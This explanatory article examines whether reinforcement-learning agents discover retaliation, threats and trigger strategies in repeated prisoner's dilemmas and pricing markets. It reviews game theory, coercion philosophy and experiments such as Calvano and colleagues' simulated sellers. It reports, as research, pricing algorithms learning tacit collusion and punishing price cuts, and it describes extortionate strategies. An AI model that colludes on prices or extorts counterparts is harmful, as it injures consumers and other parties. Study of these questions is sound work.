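# Do learning agents discover retaliation and threat strategies, and how can training discourage them?

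## Retaliation, trigger strategies and threats in repeated games

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and can react to what happened before. Each player can therefore influence the others by making their later payoffs depend on how they behave now, which isn't possible in a single encounter. Two firms that set prices every week can influence each other this way. Game theorists have studied the resulting strategies since the 1950s, including some that sustain cooperation by punishing whoever breaks it and others that benefit one player at another's expense.

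Computer programs now play such games too, when they set prices or negotiate. Many of them are learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to raise a numerical score called the reward. If punishing others raises an agent's reward, training may lead it to retaliate even if nobody programmed it to. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens and what designers can do about it, but they rely on ideas that are older than learning agents.

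### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. In a common version the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

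| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two self-interested players who play only once both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

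Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no later round remains for reward or punishment. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people play a long game of known length much as they play a game with no fixed end, until the final few rounds. To avoid the theoretical problem, theorists usually assume no known last round. They let the game continue after each round with some probability, or they weight later payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The mathematics is much the same in both cases. A payoff of 3 in every round for ever is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

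In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play this game against one another hundreds of times. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-three entrants, all of whom had the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, answering a defection at once, going back to cooperating as soon as the other player does, and being easy for the other player to understand.

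Grim trigger is harsher. A player using it cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. It is the simplest trigger strategy, the name for any rule of cooperating until the other player deviates and then punishing, whether for a set time or without end. Against a grim-trigger player, a defection earns 5 now and at most 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

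3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the discounted future punishment is too small to deter defection.

### What punishment can hold in place

Punishment can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs as an equilibrium, provided that the game's outcomes can produce it and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, because a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting.

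That allows very unequal arrangements. Suppose Bob always cooperates and Ann defects in every second round, so that Ann averages 4 per round and Bob 1.5. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection by both players, Bob's payoff would fall to 1 per round after he deviated, and he does better to keep to the pattern when δ is above about 0.84.

A dialogue on the forum LessWrong, *hell is game theory folk theorems*, gives an extreme example. A hundred prisoners each control a dial running from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. They would all like it cooler, but they all set 99. If one prisoner turns the dial down to 30, the temperature falls by 0.69 degrees for one round, but in the next round all the prisoners set 100, which makes it one degree hotter than usual. A prisoner who doesn't join in the punishment triggers another round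 of it. Setting 99 is therefore an equilibrium, because no prisoner gains by deviating alone.

Several readers reasonably objected that nobody would ever end up in this equilibrium. Two prisoners who kept their dials at 30 would bring the temperature to 98.6 even if the other ninety-eight punished them forever. That is cooler than the equilibrium, so the arrangement collapses as soon as a pair acts together. A comfortable 30 degrees is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem identifies which outcomes punishment could sustain once players reach them, but gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Which one learning agents reach depends on the training process and has to be found by running it.

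### Retaliation, threats and coercion

The same mathematics describes two uses of punishment that people judge very differently. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a ladder, gets it back broken, and refuses to lend him anything else until he has paid for the repair. This is retaliation. She lowers his payoff in response to something he did, and the prospect of it discourages him from taking advantage of her. Suppose instead that a diner tells a restaurant owner he will post a damning review of a perfectly good meal unless the meal is free. He is making a threat, which is a conditional policy of harming someone who does not comply. He is using it to get something he had no claim to.

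Strategists distinguish deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from compellence, which makes someone act. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) treats threats as tools for either purpose. This distinction does not separate retaliation from extortion, because a racketeer who warns a shopkeeper not to call the police is also practising deterrence. How the target can avoid the harm is a better test. A borrower can avoid a lender's retaliation by treating the lender fairly, while a restaurant owner threatened by a diner must give something up. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player never finishes ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. An extortionate player, such as one using the "zero-determinant" strategies that grew out of work by William Press and Freeman Dyson, makes compliance the opponent's best reply and still takes the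 larger share of the gains.

Most philosophical accounts of when a threat coerces start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry condenses into six conditions. P coerces Q if (1) P aims to keep Q from doing A; (2) P communicates a claim to Q; (3) the claim is that P will respond to A with something that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q does not do A; and (6) part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make P's response less likely. On this account, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers disagree and call the technique coercive whether or not it works.

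It is harder to tell a threat from an offer, since "I will do this if and only if you do that" fits both. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the usual answer, that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for not complying and an offer is a proposal to make them better off for complying. This distinction depends on the baseline used for comparison. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick let the slave's preference between the two baselines decide, which makes the proposal a threat. Later writers disagreed over whether coercion has to be wrongful. On a moralised view, it does, so a police officer who legitimately says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce anyone,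 while on a non-moralised view the officer does.

Anyone measuring threats between learning agents faces this problem too. An experimenter can easily compute a statistical baseline, such as the other agent's earlier earnings, but if an agent punishes by default, every pause in the punishment will look like an offer. Nozick's conditions also refer to P's aims and Q's reasons, and an agent that is only a table of numbers does not obviously have either. Experiments on such agents therefore tend to need to define threats by behaviour and payoffs.

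### Credibility and commitment

Punishment influences another player only if that player expects it, a point the economist Thomas Schelling put at the centre of his theory of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats to do what the threatener would want to do anyway from threats that the threatener must commit to in advance. A firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does is making the first kind of threat. A driver who threatens to ram a car that does not give way never wants to ram it, but he may want to commit himself to doing so, because he won't have to carry out the threat if it works.

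This leads to Schelling's paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His main illustration is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller sees the bet, the seller's best course is to accept $16,000. Reputation can also bind a party, particularly when the two sides will meet again, since backing down now would weaken every later threat. A party can also bind itself by handing the matter to an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time. Schelling and Slantchev agree that the threatened act need not hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, a driver with a new car can threaten to smash an old one. The target can defend itself by being unreachable, already committed, or visibly insured against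 the loss. These defences work only if they are in place before the threatener commits, because after that, disbelieving the threat just brings on the damage.

Tit-for-tat has its own credibility problem. If two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other can retaliate or forgive. Retaliating, as the rule requires, makes the two alternate between cooperation and defection, and the retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1−δ²). Forgiving returns both to cooperation and is worth 3/(1−δ), which is more whenever δ exceeds 2/3. But 2/3 is also the lowest δ at which steady cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat. Above that level, a player therefore does better by not carrying out the retaliation that deters defection. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that never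 occur. Tit-for-tat generally does not meet this condition. Grim trigger meets it when δ is at least 1/2, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither can gain by stopping alone.

A program's threat can also be credible because its policy is fixed and the other players know that policy. The program will carry out the punishment whether or not doing so benefits it at that moment, much as Schelling's agent carries out instructions that nobody can revoke.

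### How a learning agent could come to punish

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy, its rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. One standard method is Q-learning, which Kevin Murphy describes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every situation s and action a. The entry is a running estimate of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′, and corrects the entry:

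Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + δ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, since it would otherwise learn little about the alternatives. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and δ = 0.9. Both players have been cooperating, and the agent's entry for defecting is 20 when it randomly defects. It earns 5 and moves to a situation whose value in its table is already 10, the discounted value of earning 1 per round forever. The new estimate for defecting is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and with η = 0.1 the entry drops from 20 to 19.4. Over many new games, this entry approaches 14 and the entry for cooperating approaches 30. The agent thus learns by trial and error the same two totals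 as in the grim-trigger calculation above.

Policy-gradient methods don't use a table. The agent's policy is a set of adjustable probabilities, often the output of a neural network, and training changes them directly without first estimating what each action is worth, as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) explains. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the agent plays the game, adds up the rewards that followed each move, and adjusts its parameters to make the moves it made more probable, with larger adjustments for larger totals. Over many plays, moves that tend to precede high totals become more probable and the others less so. If defecting regularly leads to a run of 1s, its probability falls. The estimates are noisy because each total also reflects luck and everything else that happened in the game. *Reinforcement Learning techniques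 for the flavor problem in particle physics* (2025) lists this high variance as the method's main weakness, and practitioners usually add techniques to reduce it.

Neither method can produce punishment in an agent without memory. If every round looks the same to the agent, all it can learn is how often to cooperate. Its moves cannot depend on what the other player did, and the other player has no reason to hold back from defecting. The simplest remedy is to define the situation as the last few moves. A more powerful one is a recurrent neural network, which carries a compressed summary of the whole past. One remembered round is already enough for the best-known strategies:

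| Last round (own move, other's move) | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | C | C | C | D |
| Cooperate, defect | D | D | D | D |
| Defect, cooperate | C | D | D | D |
| Defect, defect | D | D | C | D |

There are sixteen such strategies, because each picks one of two actions in each of four situations. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) worked out which of them two reinforcement learners would keep using if both used the same one and each kept looking for a better one. Only three meet this condition over some range of δ: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defect meets it at any δ and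 grim trigger at any δ above 1/2. Win-stay, lose-shift never does, because its single round of punishment takes back less than the defector gained. Agents with memory can therefore punish defection, but they may still settle on mutual defection, however patient they are.

This kind of analysis also identifies only the strategies at which learning could settle, without showing whether agents will reach them. A Q-learning agent in a fixed environment provably finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks suitably. With a second learner, the environment is no longer fixed, because each agent changes its behaviour while the other is still adapting. Usui and Ueda avoided this problem by having the two players learn in turns, each against an opponent whose strategy was held fixed. When both learn at once, it is much harder to predict from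 theory where they will end up.

An agent discovers retaliation when it starts without the behaviour and learns it in training because it raises the agent's reward. The tit-for-tat program in Axelrod's tournaments did not discover retaliation, because a person wrote its rule. A language model that follows an instruction to punish defectors has not discovered it either. A language model that retaliates without such an instruction is harder to classify, because its training text includes a great deal about feuds, strikes, price wars and tit-for-tat itself, and it may be reproducing a pattern from that text. The distinction matters for prevention because changing the reward can remove the reason for a behaviour that reward produced, but may do little about one that came from a prompt or from human text.

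### What cooperation loses without retaliation

Retaliation protects cooperation, so training agents never to punish anyone, though simple, would leave them open to exploitation. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 in every round against a defector, and it gives a self-interested partner a reason to defect, since defecting against it earns 5 a round instead of 3. Of the sixteen one-round strategies, only strategies that answer a defection with a defection sustain cooperation between two self-interested learners. Schelling noted that a threat to fight back benefits both parties if it deters. Human societies also seem unable to do without some authorised use of coercion, which is why few philosophers believe that coercion is always unjustified.

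One could try to keep mild retaliation and remove the harsher kinds, roughly as a character in *hell is game theory folk theorems* argues. He says that tit-for-tat, which only withdraws cooperation, is already enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and that giving players a more harmful way to punish one another adds terrible equilibria and no good ones. This is true for the infinitely patient players in the dialogue, but harsher punishment can make cooperation possible among less patient ones. If a defection leads to a payoff of p in every later round, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 2/(5−p), which is 1/2 when p is 1. If the players could credibly hold a defector to −3 instead, the threshold would fall to 1/4, and some agents too short-sighted to cooperate under grim trigger could cooperate. But the lowest payoff a player could be held to would also fall from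 1 to −3, so an extorter could demand far more.

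## Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An early study of Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites in 1996, concentrated on how well the learners performed. Later researchers have asked which strategies the learners end up with. The game suits this question because an agent that remembers one round has a table of only eight entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. By comparing the two entries for each outcome, an observer can read the agent's whole strategy, including its response to defections that never occur in normal play.

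### What a learner should find

Usui and Ueda found that grim trigger is one of three one-round strategies that are best replies to themselves. Against a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.9, the learner comes to prefer cooperating after mutual cooperation, as in the earlier example. After any other outcome the partner will defect forever, so the learner gets 10 if it defects too and 9 if it cooperates once more and defects from then on. Its best reply is therefore to defect after everything except mutual cooperation, which is grim trigger itself. The learner adopts the punishment simply because it would lose by cooperating with a partner that has stopped cooperating.

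Learning against tit-for-tat does not produce tit-for-tat in this way. With the standard payoffs, Usui and Ueda's formulas imply that the best reply to it is to always cooperate if δ is above 2/3, to alternate between defecting and cooperating if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always defect if δ is below 1/4. None of these replies involves punishment, so an agent can learn to cooperate with a retaliating partner without learning to retaliate. If the agent becomes an unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat player then starts learning, that player does best by defecting.

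Usui and Ueda also simulated one Q-learner against an opponent with a fixed strategy, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.2, the learner should have learned to defect, but it learned grim trigger. The opponent never cooperated again after the learner's first defection, so the learner tried defecting from mutual cooperation exactly once. At the learning rate of 0.2, one trial raises the estimated value of defecting there from 0 to only 1.2, while the estimated value of cooperating climbs towards 5 for as long as cooperation lasts. When the opponent chose the wrong action 1% of the time, the learner got more experience of defecting and learned to defect always. An agent can thus learn a punishing strategy just because it has explored too little.

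Longer memory allows many more strategies. There are 65,536 that depend on the last two rounds, too many to check one by one. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) found three that are best replies to themselves for some payoffs. Two are delayed versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, which react to the round before last. With the standard payoffs, delayed grim trigger is a best reply to itself when δ is above about 0.71, but delayed win-stay, lose-shift never is.

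The third, All-or-None, cooperates only if both players made the same choice in each of the last two rounds. A defection therefore leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. With the standard payoffs, the defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so cooperation holds if 2δ + 2δ² > 2, which means δ above about 0.62. Remembering a second round thus makes a temporary punishment strong enough to deter defection. Ueda also proved that any strategy that is stable in this sense stays stable when the players can remember more rounds. This includes always defecting, so longer memory adds ways to punish but does not remove the outcome in which nobody cooperates.

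### What pairs of learners do find

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of Q-learners against each other in twelve versions of the game to see which strategies they reach in practice. In every version, a player got 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector and 25 for mutual defection. The versions combined a reward of 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation with a δ of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. In the main experiments, the agents remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. They explored often at first and then gradually less, at a rate that gave each table entry about 20 purely random trials. Training stopped when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then switched off learning and recorded 1,000 rounds of play. They did this for 1,000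 pairs in each version.

In five of the six versions where δ was 0.5 or 0.75, the agents cooperated in less than 3% of rounds. The table gives the results for five of the six versions with a higher δ, including the share of agents that learned each listed strategy. The other agents learned less familiar strategies. For comparison, the table also shows how often people cooperated in laboratory experiments with the same payoffs.

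| δ | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Win-shift, lose-shift | Always cooperate | Agents' cooperation rate | People's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 | 34% | 17% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 43% | 7% | 18% | 0% | 7% | 6% | 39% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 23% | 19% | 18% | 0% | 9% | 13% | 55% | 83% |
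| 0.90 | 48 | 3% | 8% | 15% | 0% | 56% | 11% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 64% | 7% | 60% | 88% |

Some of these agents discovered retaliation. They began with nearly uniform tables and nobody told them to punish, but between 16% and 37% learned tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Both strategies answer a defection with a defection and can return to cooperation.

The cooperation rate is a poor guide to how many agents learned to retaliate. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48, most agents learned win-shift, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Each defects after mutual cooperation just as it does after being cheated, so cooperating doesn't protect its partner. A partner that always defected would exploit it easily.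 According to Kasberger and colleagues, the pattern arises because both agents start out defecting and happen to try cooperation at about the same time, and the good payoff reinforces that choice.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning agents that have no memory of past play and so cannot retaliate. The agents still cooperated over a wide range of payoffs, in cycles interrupted by periods of defection.

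The zeros for grim trigger also depend on how Kasberger and colleagues classified agents. They counted an agent as playing grim trigger only if its pair had settled into mutual cooperation. Other agents had the same rule in their tables but were already defecting when training ended, and they were counted as always defecting because they would never cooperate again. Grim trigger is fragile among learners that explore, because a single random defection can end cooperation permanently.

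In groups of ten agents, with new partners drawn at random after each game, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main strategy among the agents that cooperated. Restarting the game cannot alone explain this change, since two agents that kept restarting with each other still learned mostly the same strategies as before. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may have contributed. Cooperation in these groups was below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least 40. An earlier version of the study, also called *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024), reported that algorithms hardly ever choose grim trigger, without making an exception for groups with changing partners. The form of punishment seems to depend on the training arrangement.

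### Estimating strategies from play

Agents that remember two or three rounds have too many possible strategies to sort by hand, and human players have no Q-table to read. For both groups, Kasberger and colleagues used strategy frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette developed for laboratory experiments. The researcher lists candidate strategies, 25 in this case, and assumes that each player has one of them, follows it with probability σ in each round, and otherwise makes a mistake. If a player's moves agree with a strategy in m rounds and disagree in n, the probability of that record under the strategy is σᵐ(1−σ)ⁿ. The method then finds the mix of strategies and the value of σ that make all the players' records together most probable.

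For example, suppose σ is 0.95 and all ten of a player's moves fit tit-for-tat, while nine fit always cooperating. Those moves have a probability of about 0.60 under tit-for-tat and 0.03 under always cooperating. But if the partner never defects, the two strategies produce identical moves, and no amount of data can distinguish them. People make enough mistakes to reveal the difference, but trained algorithms make none. Each pair of algorithms therefore played 50 rounds, and one agent was forced to depart from its strategy in three of them, chosen at random, while the other's responses were recorded. This forced-deviation test can reveal retaliation that would otherwise never be observed because the threat of it deters every defection.

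Agents with one-round memory provided a check on the method, because their strategies could also be read directly from their tables. The two approaches gave mostly similar results. At δ = 0.9 and a cooperation payoff of 48, both gave 56% for win-shift, lose-shift. At a payoff of 40, the method's estimate for always defecting was 48%, while the count from the tables was 43%.

People punished defection differently from the algorithms. The human data came from new experiments with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the four versions with δ of at least 0.9 and a cooperation payoff of at least 40, and from earlier studies for the rest. In those four versions, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies, with grim trigger and its variants alone making up 12% to 49%. Almost no people used win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift,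 which many algorithms learned. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

The two groups learned under different conditions, though. People changed partners after each game and already had a lifetime's experience of cooperation and revenge, while the algorithms had only their training. When the algorithms also changed partners, the gap in cooperation widened. The human figures are a useful benchmark for how punishment can look, but they provide little evidence about whether people would discover it without prior experience.

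### Agents with a separate punish action

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish only by defecting, and it has to learn when to do so. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) added punishment as a separate step. After each round, reinforcement learners chose whether to punish either their own partner (direct punishment) or an agent that had played with somebody else (third-party punishment). Punishing normally reduces the punisher's own reward, which gives each agent a reason to leave it to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi removed this disincentive by giving agents a net reward for punishing defectors.

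Under these incentives, punishment increased cooperation, and direct punishment worked better when agents could also choose partners and see their reputations. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation with the least training. However, populations with direct punishment but no third-party punishment earned the highest total reward.

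The preprint *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes populations of five agents that could also punish cooperators. This can help an agent when agents compete for partners, because it may look better if it damages a rival's standing. To discourage this, the designers lowered an agent's reputation by three for punishing a cooperator. Defecting lowered it by only one, and cooperating raised it by one. The agents learned when to punish, but the designers had already decided which punishments were just and made them advantageous. This is much weaker evidence that agents discover retaliation than if it had emerged in the plain prisoner's dilemma.

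Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, left even less for the agents to learn. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours and choosing only whether to cooperate or defect. A fixed rule made cooperators punish all their defecting neighbours with a set probability, 0.2 in most runs. No agent could punish a cooperator. The experiment therefore tests how learners respond to punishment.

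Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly, cooperation rose steadily as the penalty grew. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, in a game where mutual cooperation yielded 1, cooperation fell almost to zero for penalties up to about 0.62 and jumped to a high level just above that. Cooperators lost payoff by punishing, so when the penalty was small and the punisher's loss was large, agents learned to avoid that loss by defecting. In some conditions, identical settings led to nearly full defection in one run and widespread cooperation in another.

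The agents learned one behaviour that resembles retaliation. In a run where cooperation eventually spread, they came to prefer cooperating when their neighbourhood, themselves included, contained at least two cooperators, and defecting when it contained fewer. Zhao and colleagues suggest reading this as a kind of punishment. The agents withdraw cooperation, as in tit-for-tat, and they learned to do so separately from the penalties that the rule imposed.

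### When punishment appears

Patience is necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient. In the experiments of Kasberger and colleagues, agents never cooperated in the one version of the game where δ was too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. With a cooperation payoff of 40, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.4, but at δ = 0.75 the agents cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds, compared with 60% for people playing the same game.

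More exploration increases cooperation only where the punishment that agents tend to find is strong enough to deter defection. When agents explored more, with 1,000 random trials per table entry instead of 20, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to about 85% with a cooperation payoff of 40, but fell from 38% to about 8% with a payoff of 32. Usui and Ueda's condition for win-stay, lose-shift explains much of the difference. At a payoff of 40, a defector gains 10 and then loses 15 in the round of punishment, so the strategy deters a patient partner, and it became the most common strategy among agents that explored a lot. At 32, the defector gains 18 and loses only 7, so the punishment is too weak. Grim trigger could still have sustained cooperation at that payoff, but 92% of the agents learned to always defect.

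Longer memory affects the kind of punishment agents use more than how much they cooperate. At δ = 0.9 and a cooperation payoff of 40, remembering two rounds instead of one raised the estimated share of tit-for-tat and its variants from about 15% to 37%, while cooperation rose only from 39% to 42%. With three rounds, cooperation fell to 21%. Longer memory also made win-stay, lose-shift with two rounds of punishment possible, but the share of this strategy, a close relative of All-or-None, did not exceed 5% in any version.

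Starting Q-values affect how often agents cooperate, but have little effect on which strategies they learn. At δ = 0.95 and a cooperation payoff of 40, agents cooperated in 55% of rounds with the usual starting values and in 67% when every Q-value started at the value of earning 31 per round forever. The learning rate mattered mainly at the low end of its range. In the four versions most favourable to cooperation, about 70% of agents always defected when the learning rate was 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates.

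## Pricing algorithms and the dispute over whether they punish

Price competition between a few firms resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firms earn most if they all charge high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements to keep prices high. It is more lenient about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects undercutting to start a price war. Economists therefore want to know whether pricing software could learn tacit collusion by trial and error.

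Economists use a stricter definition of collusion, under which firms must reward one another for high prices and punish price cuts, so high prices alone do not prove it. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak reported that Q-learning agents competing over how much to produce held back output, which keeps prices up. But agents with no memory and no interest in future profits held back even more, even though such agents cannot punish or be deterred by punishment.

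### A simulated market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for the punishment itself. Their main simulation has two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. A firm thus loses sales when it raises its price, partly to its rival and partly because some customers buy nothing. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. This is the competitive outcome. If they jointly maximised their total profit, as a monopolist would, each would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338.

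A Q-learning algorithm sets each firm's price, choosing from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It receives both firms' prices from the previous period and, after choosing, its own profit. It has no information about demand or the other algorithm. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, its table has 3,375 entries. Nobody instructs the algorithms to cooperate or punish, and they can communicate only through prices.

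The setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely uses a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15. In this setting, random exploration fades slowly, and an algorithm still picks a random price 67% of the time after 100,000 periods. Random choice alone tries each table entry about 20 times. Training stops when neither algorithm's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods, which usually takes between 400,000 and several million periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for every setting.

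They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the main setting the index averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per firm. The average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds. It fell to 0.16 when the discount factor was only 0.35, and algorithms without memory also earned little more than the competitive profit. Both results fit the idea that the threat of future punishment supported the high prices.

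### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested this idea directly by forcing one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The table shows the average outcome when both algorithms had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price. The profits follow from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the algorithm forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the algorithm forced to cut |
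|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| 3 to about 7 | rising gradually | rising gradually | rising gradually |
| Later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

The rival cannot react in period 1 because both firms set their prices at the same time. In period 2, it cuts its price by 13%. The first algorithm gained about 0.03 from undercutting in period 1 but loses about 0.07 in period 2, with further losses while prices recover. Its total discounted profit ends up about 3% lower than if it had never cut its price. Across all starting prices and sizes of cut, more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

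Calvano and colleagues had good reasons to call this punishment. The rival reacted about as strongly to a small price cut as to a large one. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price from 1.78 to just 1.74, both dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, far below the price that had triggered the reaction. A system drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot like this. The algorithm that had made the forced cut also kept its own price low in period 2, although its rival's last price was still high, which makes sense only if its table already reflected the coming price war. Across the learning settings, harsher reactions were correlated with higher profits, with a coefficient of 0.76.

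The reaction is milder than the punishments in most theoretical models, since prices stay above the competitive level. Grim trigger never appeared, which Calvano and colleagues say is because it breaks down easily when learners explore.

Another of their checks is more informative than the price-cut test, though critics have discussed it less. They calculated each trained algorithm's most profitable reply to its rival's fixed strategy, including replies that undercut permanently. In about half of the sessions, both algorithms were already playing a best reply at the prices they had reached. On average, the algorithms earned only 0.2% less than the best possible profit. If a rival had charged 1.78 whatever happened, permanently undercutting it would have raised profit by about 10%. Most of these algorithms must therefore have reacted to price cuts strongly enough to remove nearly all the gain.

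The behaviour weakened in harder conditions. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When a firm entered and left the market at random, punishments were mild and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. The algorithms had also adapted to the partners they trained with. When the researchers paired them with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before recovering through further learning.

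Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that take turns setting prices. With few prices to choose from, they could reach collusive equilibria. With more, they increasingly ended up in cycles. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes how prices in these cycles drift downwards and then jump back up. The average price is still above the competitive level. Whether the agents show a clear pattern of punishment therefore depends partly on how finely the designer divides the range of prices.

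### Price wars after price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, like price cuts, set off aggressive price wars between these algorithms. A rival that wants high prices has no reason to punish a price rise, which also brings it customers. Some algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from them. They argue that this casts doubt on the usual reading of a price war after a forced price cut as punishment for cheating, since a price war can follow a change in either direction.

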